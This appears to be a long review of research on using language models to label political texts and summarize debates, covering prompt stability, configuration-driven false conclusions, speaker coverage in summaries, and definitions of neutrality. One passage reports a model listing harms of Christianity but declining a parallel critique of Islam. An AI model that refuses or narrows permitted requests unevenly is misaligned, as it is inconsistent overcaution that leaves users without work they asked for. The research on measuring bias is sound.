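Different models have learned different things about politics and language. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that even leading models persistently disagree and that each may have its own pattern of errors. An estimate therefore depends on which model produced the labels unless that model's error rates are the same for all the groups being compared, and error rates often differ between political parties.

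Random differences between runs mostly average out over thousands of statements, but changing the prompt's wording or the model can shift many labels in the same direction. A researcher who only repeats the same prompt is therefore checking the source of variation least likely to bias the results.

### Prompt-stability scoring

Barrie and colleagues offer free software that measures how much labels vary. It works as follows:

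1. The researcher writes a baseline prompt and selects a sample of texts (up to 500 in the published tests).
2. The model labels the sample 30 times with the same prompt. The software calculates Krippendorff's alpha, treating each run as a separate coder.
3. A second model writes ten paraphrases of the prompt. The instruction about the format of the reply stays the same.
4. The first model labels the sample with each paraphrase, and the software calculates alpha again, treating each paraphrase as a coder.
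5. The software repeats steps 3 and 4 with the paraphrasing model set to higher temperatures, which makes the paraphrases stray further from the original.

As a rough guide, an alpha below 0.8 at low temperatures is a warning, because the paraphrases still mean much the same as the original. At high temperatures, a low alpha may only mean that the paraphrases have become garbled.

The published tests covered twelve tasks, mostly with GPT-3.5. Repeated runs usually agreed closely, especially when placing British manifestos on a ten-point ideological scale. Paraphrasing the prompt had a larger effect. Agreement scores fell below 0.8, or fluctuated widely, even at fairly low temperatures for stance toward Donald Trump in tweets and for the tone of news articles. The same happened when sorting survey answers about the most important issue facing Britain, mainly because many replies were not in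 the requested format. Agreement rose sharply once the researchers removed those replies. The full set of tests cost about $158, and for most datasets 2 percent of the texts was enough to show the main patterns.

In *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024), Törnberg suggested that a stability check could make validation unnecessary. The later article, which Törnberg co-wrote, treats the check as a step before validation. This more cautious position is right, because in the Austrian experiment the Llama models had an alpha close to 1 across repeated runs while party names still shifted their labels.

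The score also doesn't take party into account. In the example with three prompts, alpha is 0.94 between prompts 1 and 2, and 0.73 between prompts 1 and 3. A researcher who relied on the 0.8 guideline would accept prompts 1 and 2, even though they disagree about which party is more hostile, and would worry about prompts 1 and 3, which agree. To avoid this, the researcher can calculate the gap between the parties under each paraphrase and report the range along with the score.

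### When one choice changes the effect of another

McLaren and colleagues tested whether researchers can find the best model and style of prompt once and then use them for every task. They ran six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on four tasks: rating speakers' approval of proposals in meetings of EU finance ministers, judging how close or distant climate impacts seem in European Parliament speeches, classifying the tone of US economic news, and assigning New Zealand parliamentary speeches to topics.

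A different model had the highest F1 on each task. The effects of prompting techniques also depended on the model and the task. The table shows some of the larger changes.

| Model and task | Change to the prompt | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, climate speeches | "You are an expert political scientist…" | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1, climate speeches | Reason step by step | 0.57 | 0.64 |
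| DeepSeek R1, economic news | Reason step by step | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek R1, climate speeches | Add labeled examples | 0.39 | 0.68 |

Giving the model an expert persona or asking it to reason step by step made almost no difference on average across models. Adding examples to the prompt lowered the average F1 of GPT-OSS and Qwen 3, the two models that scored highest without them. Mishra and colleagues found that randomly chosen examples lowered F1 in all 12 of their comparisons, while examples similar to the text generally raised it.

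Some of the variation in the climate task may be due to chance. Only about 110 of its 1,037 sentences mentioned environmental impacts, and the final step, classifying the impact as near or distant, applied to about 45. The models also ran at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, which adds randomness. But a different model did best on each task, so a good result on one political task is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

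### How often the conclusion changes

Readers of a study care about its conclusion, which F1 doesn't measure. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often changing the configuration leads to a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. They tested each hypothesis first with human labels and then with the labels from each configuration.

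The study defines a configuration's "risk" as the average of two error rates. The first is how often it found a significant difference where the human labels showed none, and the second is how often it missed or reversed a difference that the human labels did show. For GPT-4o, these rates were 26 percent and 36 percent, so its risk was 31 percent. The other large models had similar risks, and the smallest had about 50 percent, close to the 53 percent that random labels would produce. Correctly identified differences were often estimated at the wrong size. Even for GPT-4o, only 2.7 percent of them were within 10 percent of their true size.

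Two of the datasets contained relevant political text. One had sentences from British manifestos between 1987 and 2010, which researchers can use to test whether the Conservatives took more right-wing economic positions than Labour. The other had politicians' tweets, and the task was to name the politician's party. The table shows the risk for six of the stronger models.

| Model | Manifestos: economic left or right | Manifestos: socially liberal or conservative | Tweets: author's party |
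|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 27% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7% | 21% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25% | 23% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24% | 21% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26% | 28% | 44% |

Llama-3.1-70B was the safest of these models for economic policy, while a much smaller Llama model had a risk of 56 percent on the same task. The larger Qwen2.5 model was no safer than the smaller one on economic policy and much less safe on tweets. Small differences between models mean little, because each manifesto column is based on only 28 hypotheses, and about two-thirds of those compared texts by keyword, length or random split rather than by information such as party.

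The overall figure of 31 percent also needs careful interpretation. A conclusion counted as wrong even if the human labels gave a *p*-value of 0.04 and the model's labels gave 0.06, though the two results are nearly the same. Baumann and colleagues found that in 39 percent of GPT-4o's wrong conclusions, its estimate did not differ significantly from the one based on human labels. However, they removed texts on which human coders disagreed, so a real collection that includes ambiguous statements could be harder to classify. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones probably carry less risk, though the gains within each model family shrank as models grew.

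### How prompts can matter so little and so much

Baumann and colleagues also calculated how often a dishonest researcher could find at least one configuration that gives a chosen wrong answer.

| The researcher can choose from | Invent a difference | Hide a difference | Reverse a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 models and all prompts | 94.4% | 98.1% | 68.3% |
| The seven best models and all prompts | 69.7% | 68.1% | 19.9% |
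| The seven best models, if two prompts must agree | 59.0% | 61.4% | 13.3% |
| The seven best models, if two models must agree | 61.1% | 62.1% | 14.5% |

Yet in a statistical analysis of what predicts wrong conclusions, the type of prompt accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variance. The two results can both be true because the analysis tested whether some kinds of prompt, such as those with examples or detailed instructions, are safer on average, while the table shows whether any available configuration gives the wrong answer to a particular question.

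Suppose a researcher tests the same ten hypotheses with each of two prompts. The first prompt gives wrong answers on hypotheses 1, 2 and 3, and the second on 4, 5 and 6. Both have a risk of 30 percent, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variation in risk. But a researcher who is free to pick a prompt for each hypothesis can get a wrong answer on six of the ten.

Trying more configurations raises the chance that at least one gives a wrong conclusion. If each had a 31 percent chance of doing so and the errors were independent, the chance for five configurations would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent. Real errors are not independent, so the chance rises more slowly.

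The variance analysis also does not rule out large effects of individual prompts. It explained only 15 percent of the variation in wrong conclusions, and it did not include the individual paraphrase as a predictor. It controlled for F1, so it would miss any reduction in wrong conclusions that a better prompt achieves by raising accuracy. For a given model and task, the best and worst prompts differed by more than 10 F1 points on average.

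The 94.4 percent figure comes from choosing among several prompts and 18 models, some of them very weak. It is sometimes wrongly taken to mean that rewording one prompt is enough to support any conclusion. The 69.7 percent figure for the seven best models is closer to what a researcher could achieve with choices a careful reviewer would accept. Even that is high enough that readers should not trust a result from a single unexplained configuration.

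### Reducing the risk, and what it costs

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human-coded texts to reduce accidental errors. Simply replacing some of the model's labels with human ones helped little, and false findings still occurred in 30 to 38 percent of cases where there was no difference.

Statistical corrections were much better at reducing false findings. The researchers tested design-based supervised learning and a related method that has people code more of the texts the model is likely to get wrong. With 100 human labels, the related method reduced false findings to the intended 5 percent. But the corrections missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected labels did, in some cases by 60 percentage points.

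Using only human labels worked surprisingly well. With 100 labels, false findings occurred about 10 percent of the time. With 1,000, the overall risk was about 20 percent, lower on average than for any method that used a model. Adding labels from a strong model could still help when only a few human labels were available. Using the human labels to choose the best model for each task reduced the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

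This is less favorable to correction than the worked example with parties A and B, in which adding the model's labels gave more precise shares than human labels alone. That example assumed a model with 90 percent accuracy and 200 human-coded statements from each party. Many of the models in this study were much less accurate, and the researchers sometimes had too few human labels for a correction to work and had to rerun it with different settings. Correction can also make the results depend less on the choice of model, as in the German study, but these error rates don't measure that benefit.

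Baumann and colleagues suggest using uncorrected labels when missing a real difference would be worse than reporting a false one. This is risky advice for comparisons between parties. Uncorrected labels show more real differences partly because they produce more differences overall, and a reader cannot tell which ones are real.

### Model versions

A model's name often doesn't identify it precisely. A company can update or withdraw a model that people use over the internet, and later researchers then can't repeat the study. McLaren and colleagues used only downloadable models for this reason, but the names still misled them. The 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 did better than most of the larger versions. Its developers had built the versions from different underlying models, but the names in the software didn't indicate this.

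Switching to a new version of a model can also create a false trend. Suppose a researcher labels speeches as a parliament publishes them, and the company that provides the model replaces it halfway through the term. If the new version labels guarded remarks as hostile more often, the party that makes the most of these remarks will seem to have become more hostile that month. The researcher can detect this by having both versions label the same older speeches.

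Using one version of the model throughout avoids the problem, and *Prompt Selection Matters* (Abraham, Arnal and Marie, 2025) recommends keeping a frozen copy. But the paper also notes that models may label texts that were in their training data better than newer ones. A frozen model's accuracy could therefore fall as the speeches become more recent, so the human-coded sample has to cover the whole period.

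### Hidden choices in human coding

A defender of language models could object that human coding is no better. A research team chooses its coders, writes their instructions, trains them and decides when they are ready, and another team could have made different choices at every step. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that human coders also disagree, though less when the codebook is clearer. Most studies collect only one set of human labels, so nobody knows whether a second set would have led to the same conclusion.

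Much of this objection is right, and Baumann and colleagues accept that "annotator hacking" is possible in theory. They argue that cost makes it impractical on a large scale. A researcher who wanted five sets of human labels to choose from would have to pay for all five, and the coders would know that the other sets existed. Baumann and colleagues spent roughly $520 to label about 145,000 texts with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, using several prompts, and failed attempts need not leave a trace.

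The low cost of labeling with models also makes studies that use them easier to check. If the texts and prompts are public, a critic can try twenty other configurations in an afternoon, whereas checking human labels would require recruiting and training a new team. The studies here also judge models against human labels, whose stability is mostly unknown. Baumann and colleagues found no link between how well human coders agreed on a task and how risky the models' labels were, but this is weak evidence because, for most tasks, they had already removed the texts on which coders disagreed.

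### What preregistration and full reporting achieve

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, model, prompt and settings before labelling the data. It prevents a researcher from choosing a configuration because of its results. The chosen configuration may still be a poor one, and even an honest researcher who preregisters a single configuration can reach a wrong conclusion. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the researcher tried other configurations beforehand. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to a model that has not yet been released, so that nobody can have tried it.

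Keeping the prompt fixed keeps the comparison with human coders fair. If a researcher revises the model's instructions twenty times but gives the coders the original, higher agreement may only reflect the revisions. McLaren and colleagues recommend giving the model the coders' own codebook, comparing several models without examples in the prompt, and keeping the best one. Researchers should then test whether adding examples helps, and try other prompt styles only if the results are still unsatisfactory.

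Testing on held-out human-coded texts gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy, but a researcher could still choose between two equally accurate prompts according to which party each one makes look worse. To prevent this, researchers should choose the configuration before they see any results by party.

Reporting the results from every configuration is the most direct test of stability. The table of invented and hidden differences shows that requiring two prompts or two models to agree is a weak substitute, because a determined researcher can search for a pair that agrees. Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistering a set of configurations and publishing all the results.

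Other researchers also need enough detail to repeat the work. McLaren and colleagues ask for the model's exact version and size, any compression, the full prompt, the sampling settings, the number of examples and how the researchers chose them, the hardware, and the time and energy used. Baumann and colleagues also ask for the configurations researchers tried and rejected, the reasons for the final choice, and the labels themselves.

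For a study of parties, the list should also include the gap between the parties under each configuration. In the example at the start, the researcher would report gaps of +2, −2 and +2 points. Two of the three prompts produce a gap in the same direction, but that majority would not settle which party is more hostile. The researcher would need to read the 400 statements that changed labels and have human coders check them.

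## Fair representation in summaries of debates and speeches

A summary is harder to check than a label because it has to leave things out. If 25 politicians speak for 300 words each and a parliament publishes a 300-word summary, it has to cut 96 percent of the words, and two careful editors could keep different parts without either making a mistake. Omissions become a problem for neutrality when summaries regularly leave out more of what one party's members say than of what another's say.

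### Four ways to treat a speaker unfairly

A summary can be unfair to a speaker through omission, misattribution, changed wording or tone, or the order and prominence it gives to different views. Omission and misattribution are the easiest to express as numbers:

- inclusion = the speaker's points that the summary reports under the speaker's name ÷ all points the speaker made
- faithfulness = points that the summary correctly attributes to the speaker ÷ all points that it attributes to the speaker

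A speaker's inclusion is the share of her points that the summary attributes to her, and her faithfulness is the share of the points attributed to her that she actually made. If a politician makes five points and the summary attributes three to her, only two of which she made, her inclusion is 2/5 and her faithfulness is 2/3. A model has inclusion bias if it systematically omits some speakers' content, which lowers their average inclusion. It has hallucination bias if it systematically attributes to some speakers content that they did not express, which lowers their average faithfulness. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, take both terms from Steen and Markert's research on news summaries. One bias can occur without the other, since a summary that never mentions a party cannot misreport its views.

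A summary can attribute every point correctly and still change how a speaker comes across. "She raised concerns about hospital staffing" keeps the subject of an angry statement about nurses but loses the anger. Softening everyone's language equally may do little harm, but softening only one party's attacks makes the other party look more aggressive. *Machine Minds and Political Divides* (Greene, Cross and Greene) looks for such changes by placing European Parliament speeches and their summaries on the same political scale. If one party's summaries are consistently closer to the center than its speeches, the model has made that party look more moderate.

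A complete and accurate summary may open with the government's case and leave the opposition's to the last line, which many readers never reach. Measures of inclusion and faithfulness would not detect this.

### How standard scores miss a reversed position

Developers often score summaries automatically by their overlap with the source text. One common score, ROUGE-2, is the share of the source's two-word sequences that also appear in the summary. For example, the two source sentences "John supports the proposal. Paul opposes the proposal." contain six such sequences. Swapping the names reverses both men's positions but preserves four of the six, for a score of 0.67. The accurate paraphrase "John is in favor. Paul is against it." preserves none and scores 0.

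BERTScore penalizes paraphrase less because it compares the meanings of words, using numbers that a language model computes for each word in context. But it does not check who said what. Cunningham and colleagues show this with a toy debate about office spending, in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul thinks the proposal is a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries.

| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole debate | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
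|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions reversed | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo omitted | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Both whole-debate scores rank the accurate paraphrase last, below a summary that reverses two people's opinions. The last column shows Cunningham and colleagues' proposed alternative, which scores each speaker separately and averages the results. It ranks the paraphrase above the two faulty summaries, but only slightly. Rewording still lowers the score by 0.21 points, compared with 0.27 for reversing two positions, so a low score may only mean that a model paraphrased freely.

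### Reconstructing each speaker's contribution

Scoring speakers separately requires finding out what a summary attributes to each of them. The method has four steps:

1. A language model summarizes the debate.
2. A second model, Qwen3, receives the summary and a speaker's name. It extracts the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that the summary attributes to that speaker.
3. BERTScore compares this reconstruction with the original speech.
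4. A regression tests whether the scores depend on when the speaker spoke, in which language, and for which party.

If the summary omits a speaker, it contains nothing from which to reconstruct their speech. If it attributes John's opinion to Paul, Paul's reconstruction will not match his speech. BERTScore's recall measures how much of the speech reappears in the reconstruction, so a gap in recall points to inclusion bias. Its precision measures how much of the reconstruction the speech supports, so a gap in precision points to hallucination bias.

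Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups. They chose older debates because the parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, each summarized every debate in four ways from the multilingual transcript and in the same four ways from the English translation, producing 2,000 summaries in total.

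Three human experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96 percent of them accurate. Using other models for the second step gave similar scores, with correlations of at least 0.74. These checks support the reconstruction step, but they do not show that a higher BERTScore means a reader would understand the speaker better, so the scores measure fair treatment only indirectly.

### Speakers lost in the middle

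Language models tend to use material in the middle of a long input less. The table shows the scores implied by the study's regression for the first, middle, and last speakers in a debate. In a one-step summary, the model receives the whole debate at once. The staged method, explained below, breaks the work into smaller tasks.

| Model | One step: first | One step: middle | One step: last | Staged: first | Staged: middle | Staged: last |
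|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In Sonnet's one-step summaries, a speaker in the middle of the debate scored less than half as high as the first speaker. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored the end of the debate and left out many middle speakers. GPT-5 showed only a small decline, so the problem may be less serious in stronger models released since.

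An order effect can produce partisan bias even though it is not political in itself. If a parliament's rules let large parties speak first, a model that favors early speakers will favor large parties.

The researchers also told the models to give equal attention to all speakers, but this did not significantly reduce the order effect in any model. GPT-5's scores fell for speakers throughout the debate, including from 0.42 to 0.28 for a speaker in the middle.

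### Summarizing in stages

Breaking up the task worked better. In the staged method, the model first summarizes each speech separately, using a template with headings for the issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combines the entries under each heading into one summary, and writes a final summary from those four. For a debate with 25 speeches, the model produces 30 texts instead of one.

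This reduced the differences in score between early, middle and late speakers in every model, though partly by lowering the scores of those who had done best. For Sonnet, the middle speaker's score rose from 0.17 to 0.26, while the first speaker's fell from 0.46 to 0.38.

Summarizing each speech first was not enough to represent speakers evenly without the step that grouped the content by theme. When Phi-4 combined the speech summaries directly, the implied score for the last speaker rose to 0.55, while the middle speaker's stayed at 0.08. A list of 25 short summaries is still a long input, so a speaker's position in it could still affect the result.

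### Differences by language and party

Speakers of languages with fewer resources also fared worse. Cunningham and colleagues used the number of Wikipedia articles in a language to roughly estimate how much of it the models had seen in training. Contrary to their expectations, the disadvantage remained when the models worked from official English translations. Staged summarizing did little to reduce it.

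One suggested explanation for the language effect is that the official translations had already lost information, because translators often worked through a third language. The effect could also come from the measurement. BERTScore compared each English reconstruction with the speech in its original language, using a multilingual model that may handle some languages badly. If so, even a perfect summary would get a lower score in those languages. The language effect was smaller than the effect of speaking order.

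In summaries by the Claude models, speakers from left-of-center groups scored higher than others, after adjusting for speaking order. Phi-4 showed a similar pattern, but only in staged summaries, which corrected the order effect. Its one-step summaries left out too many speakers for any difference between parties to be measurable.

The gap was mainly in recall, meaning the summaries included more of what left-of-center speakers had said. There is weaker evidence that the summaries misrepresented other parties no more often than left-of-center ones. The researchers gave a speaker missing from a summary a precision of 1, since the summary attributed nothing false to them. A party that a model often omits will therefore tend to look accurately represented when measured by precision.

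Part of the gap may also have causes other than political bias, because the regression did not adjust for the length of speeches or for repetition within a party. If ten members of the largest group, the center-right European People's Party, make the same point, a good summary reports it once and names two or three of them, and the others get low scores. Such repetition would not explain a disadvantage for small groups on the right. The debates are also 20 years old, so it is unclear whether the pattern would hold for today's parties and issues.

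### Wording and balance in news summaries

Studies of news summaries provide better evidence about wording. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested the summarizing features of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet on 13,777 articles from 15 US outlets. A language model labeled the stance of each article and summary toward the two main parties. The table shows how often an article that took a side received a more neutral summary, averaged across the browsers.

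| Stance of the article | Articles | More neutral summary |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 34.9% |
| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 33.3% |
| Pro-Republican | 835 | 41.2% |
| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 22.6% |

The summaries softened praise and criticism of Democrats about equally, but they softened praise of Republicans much more often than criticism of them. The difference was largest in Edge, where they softened praise of Republicans 53 percent of the time and criticism 24 percent of the time. Anti-Republican articles outnumbered pro-Republican ones by 5 to 1 overall, and by about 6.6 to 1 among articles whose summaries kept their stance.

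A check of factual accuracy would have missed this. On average, the source article supported 82.8 percent of a summary's sentences, and within each browser that share hardly varied among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

The softening does not prove that the models prefer Democrats. After reading a sample of the texts, Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles may express the two stances differently. For instance, an article might praise a politician with adjectives, which a summary can easily omit, but criticize one by reporting an indictment, which a summary has to include.

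In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on summaries that combine several articles about the same event. In one test, they gave the models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles and used a classifier to estimate the political leaning of the summaries. An even split would give each leaning 0.33.

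| Model | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

All 13 models underrepresented the center, with shares between 0.04 and 0.22. Ten gave more weight to the right than to the left, but the direction varied by family and sometimes by size. Most Gemma models and all Llama models leaned right. The smallest Qwen model leaned left, and the largest leaned right.

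The underrepresentation of the center may be partly an artifact of the classifier. If the classifier rarely recognizes centrist writing, every model will appear to underrepresent the center. The differences between models are harder to explain this way, because the same classifier labeled the output of every model.

Asking for fairness in the prompt helped some models and not others. It also led the summaries to mention fewer of the people and organizations in the articles. Unlike the European Parliament study, this one found no significant effect of input order. Its inputs averaged about four articles and contained fewer than 5,000 words, so there was much less text in the middle for a model to overlook.

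### Whether the studies agree on a direction

Three other studies differ on which side summaries favor. In *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025) found a consistent pro-Democratic tendency in several models' summaries of 20,344 articles on five issues, including gun control and healthcare.

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) found almost no political bias in news summaries. The researchers asked four models for neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets, then measured how similar each summary was to left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same event. Gemini's summaries were closer to right-leaning coverage than GPT's were, but by only 0.005 on the similarity scale.

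*Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 100 videos of speeches and debates in the US Congress. The models received only the transcripts and wrote 100-word summaries. An AI judge, a language model that rates another model's output, scored the summaries' neutrality from 1 to 5. With a neutral prompt, the models' average scores ranged from 3.64 to 4.66.

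These scores do not show which side the summaries favor, because a summary loses points for endorsing either one. They are also a weak measure of representation. The judge looked for endorsement of partisan views, so a dispassionate summary that left out every Democrat might still score well on neutrality.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | How fully a summary covers each speaker | Left-of-center speakers covered more fully, most clearly by Claude models |
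| Xia and colleagues | Whether a summary softens an article's stance | Praise of Republicans softened more often than criticism |
| Vijay and colleagues | Political leaning of summaries | Pro-Democratic |
| Huang and colleagues | Leaning of summaries of balanced articles | Center underrepresented; ten of 13 models favored the right over the left |
| Zhang and colleagues | Similarity to left- and right-leaning coverage | Nearly balanced |
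| Panchagnula and colleagues | Endorsement of partisan views | No direction measured |

In three of the six results, the summaries favored the left or the Democrats, but this does not establish that AI summaries generally do, because the studies used different models and texts and measured different things. For example, a summary could include more of what left-wing speakers said but use wording that a classifier labels right-leaning. A finding about one model's news summaries is therefore a poor guide to how another model will summarize parliamentary debates.

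### How much space each party deserves

Judging whether a summary gives a party too little space requires a standard for how much it should receive, even if inclusion is measured perfectly. The standard could be equal space for every party, space proportional to speaking time or seats, or space based on the importance of the arguments, regardless of who makes them.

In a hypothetical debate on admitting foreign nurses, party A gives 12 speeches and party B gives 6, all equally long. Party A holds 60 percent of the two parties' seats. Its speakers make two distinct arguments, that hospitals lack staff and that the nurses would pay taxes. Party B's speakers make four, about training local nurses, housing, language skills, and the harm to countries that lose their nurses. The summary has 300 words.

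| Standard | Party A | Party B | Words per speech, A | Words per speech, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space per party | 150 | 150 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Proportional to speaking time | 200 | 100 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Proportional to seats | 180 | 120 | 15 | 20 |
| Equal space per argument | 100 | 200 | 8.3 | 33.3 |

Party B's fair share ranges from a third to two-thirds of the summary, depending on the standard. Cunningham and colleagues require equal accuracy for every speaker, which in this example comes closest to the speaking-time standard. Huang and colleagues measure how equally a summary represents the sides and how far it departs from their shares of the input. The 150–150 summary represents the parties equally but gives party A 17 percentage points less than its share of the debate. The 200–100 summary matches the debate but has a gap of 33 points between the parties. A summary can meet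 both standards only if the parties spoke for the same amount of time.

Election authorities face the same choice when they divide free broadcasting time. An election standard quoted by the Carter Center, a US organization that observes elections, allows either strictly equal shares or shares based on election results. The ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, describes equal shares as suitable for a country's first democratic election, when no party has a track record, but only temporarily. When there are many small parties, equal shares give each too little time. Similarly, ten parties would get only 30 words each in a 300-word summary.

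Proportional shares reflect what voters chose, but critics consider them unfair to new parties. The ACE Project notes that many countries therefore guarantee every party a minimum. A summary also needs a minimum for each party, because a party with one speech out of 18 would get about 17 words under the speaking-time standard, which is barely enough to state a position.

A summary could also divide its words by a mixed formula. According to the Carter Center, guidelines from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, give the example of dividing half the airtime equally and half by votes or seats. In the nurses debate, using speaking time in place of votes, party A would get 175 words and party B 125.

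The European Parliament's rules already compromise between equal and proportional representation by dividing one part of the speaking time equally among the political groups and another in proportion to their size (Mańko, 2024, *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure*). A summary that gives each group space in proportion to its speaking time preserves this compromise, while one that gives every group equal space would compensate small groups a second time.

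Allocating space by argument probably suits readers best, since they learn little from repeated points. But somebody has to decide which arguments are distinct and how much each matters. An editor who treated housing and language skills as a single argument about integration would count five arguments instead of six, and party B's share would fall from 200 words to 180. When a model makes these decisions, any political slant it has can affect the result, and readers cannot tell from the summary how it made them.

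All the standards based on parties can also hide disagreement within a party. If one member of party A opposes admitting the nurses, a summary can give the party its full 200 words without mentioning that member. Models tend to neglect minority views. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one of them about tariffs, and asked participants whether they held a minority view. Every model's summaries represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

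Research on electing committees offers a way to protect groups of like-minded people without relying on party labels. If a six-point summary covers 18 speakers, any three who agree are entitled to at least one point. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) develops formal guarantees of proportional representation for summaries of opinions, though they depend on how accurately the language model answers questions about people's views. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) uses related voting rules to identify views that a summary neglects. In a test on public comments, the method showed that a ten-statement summary underrepresented people who wanted better traffic flow. Under the three-speaker rule, a lone dissenter within a party would not be entitled to a point, even if their speech was the most newsworthy of the debate.

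## Definitions of a neutral answer

Researchers can check a summary against the speeches it came from, but an answer to "Should hospitals recruit more foreign nurses?" has no such source, so they need another standard to judge whether it is neutral. The five main proposals are to give mirrored requests equal treatment, avoid any slant that readers notice, win equal approval from both sides, follow editorial rules for each type of question, or follow Wikipedia's policy on neutrality.

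### Symmetry between mirrored requests

A model is symmetric if it gives equally good and equally warm answers to opposing requests, such as "Argue for recruiting more foreign nurses" and "Argue for recruiting fewer". Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests this with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories and jokes. An AI judge compares the answers to each pair for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether each answer acknowledges the other side and whether the model refused.

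Gemini 2.5 Pro treated both sides evenly in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 in 66. Small differences between these scores mean little, because some models ran with their companies' standing instructions and others without. The main judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of pairs, while human raters in a similar test agreed on 85 percent. The two AI judges applied slightly different standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude gave more weight than GPT-5 did to whether the two answers were comparable in substance and presentation.

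Comparing a model's answers to paired requests can reveal bias that neither answer shows alone. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to criticize Christianity, and it listed ten kinds of harm. Asked to criticize Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered a narrower critique of certain laws and movements. Either answer might be defensible alone, so OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which scores answers individually for faults such as one-sided coverage that the user did not request, could miss this difference.

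Phan and colleagues use two scores because a model can do well on one by doing badly on the other. Sentiment Consistency measures whether the rhetoric in the two answers matches, and a model can raise it by hedging everything. Helpfulness Consistency measures how fully the model does what the user asks, and a model can raise it by enthusiastically adopting the slant of every request. GPT-5.5 scored 38 percent on the first and 76 percent on the second. Training a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts raised its Sentiment Consistency from 21 to 62 percent and its Helpfulness Consistency from 52 to 95 percent.

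The name "Helpfulness Consistency" is slightly misleading because the score is an average over all answers. A model that was 100 percent helpful to the left and 50 percent helpful to the right would score 75 percent, the same as a model that was 75 percent helpful to both.

Symmetry is a poor definition of neutrality when the evidence strongly favors one side. A model asked to "Explain why vaccines are safe" and "Explain why vaccines are dangerous" can offer equally strong evidence only by weakening the first answer or exaggerating the second. Someone also has to decide which requests count as counterparts. Phan and colleagues pair Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, but two presidents with different records may deserve different criticism.

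### No perceived slant

Under one definition, an answer is neutral if people of both parties see no slant in it, meaning they don't think it favors either political side. For *Measuring Perceived Slant*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked 24 models 30 political questions. They showed pairs of answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments.

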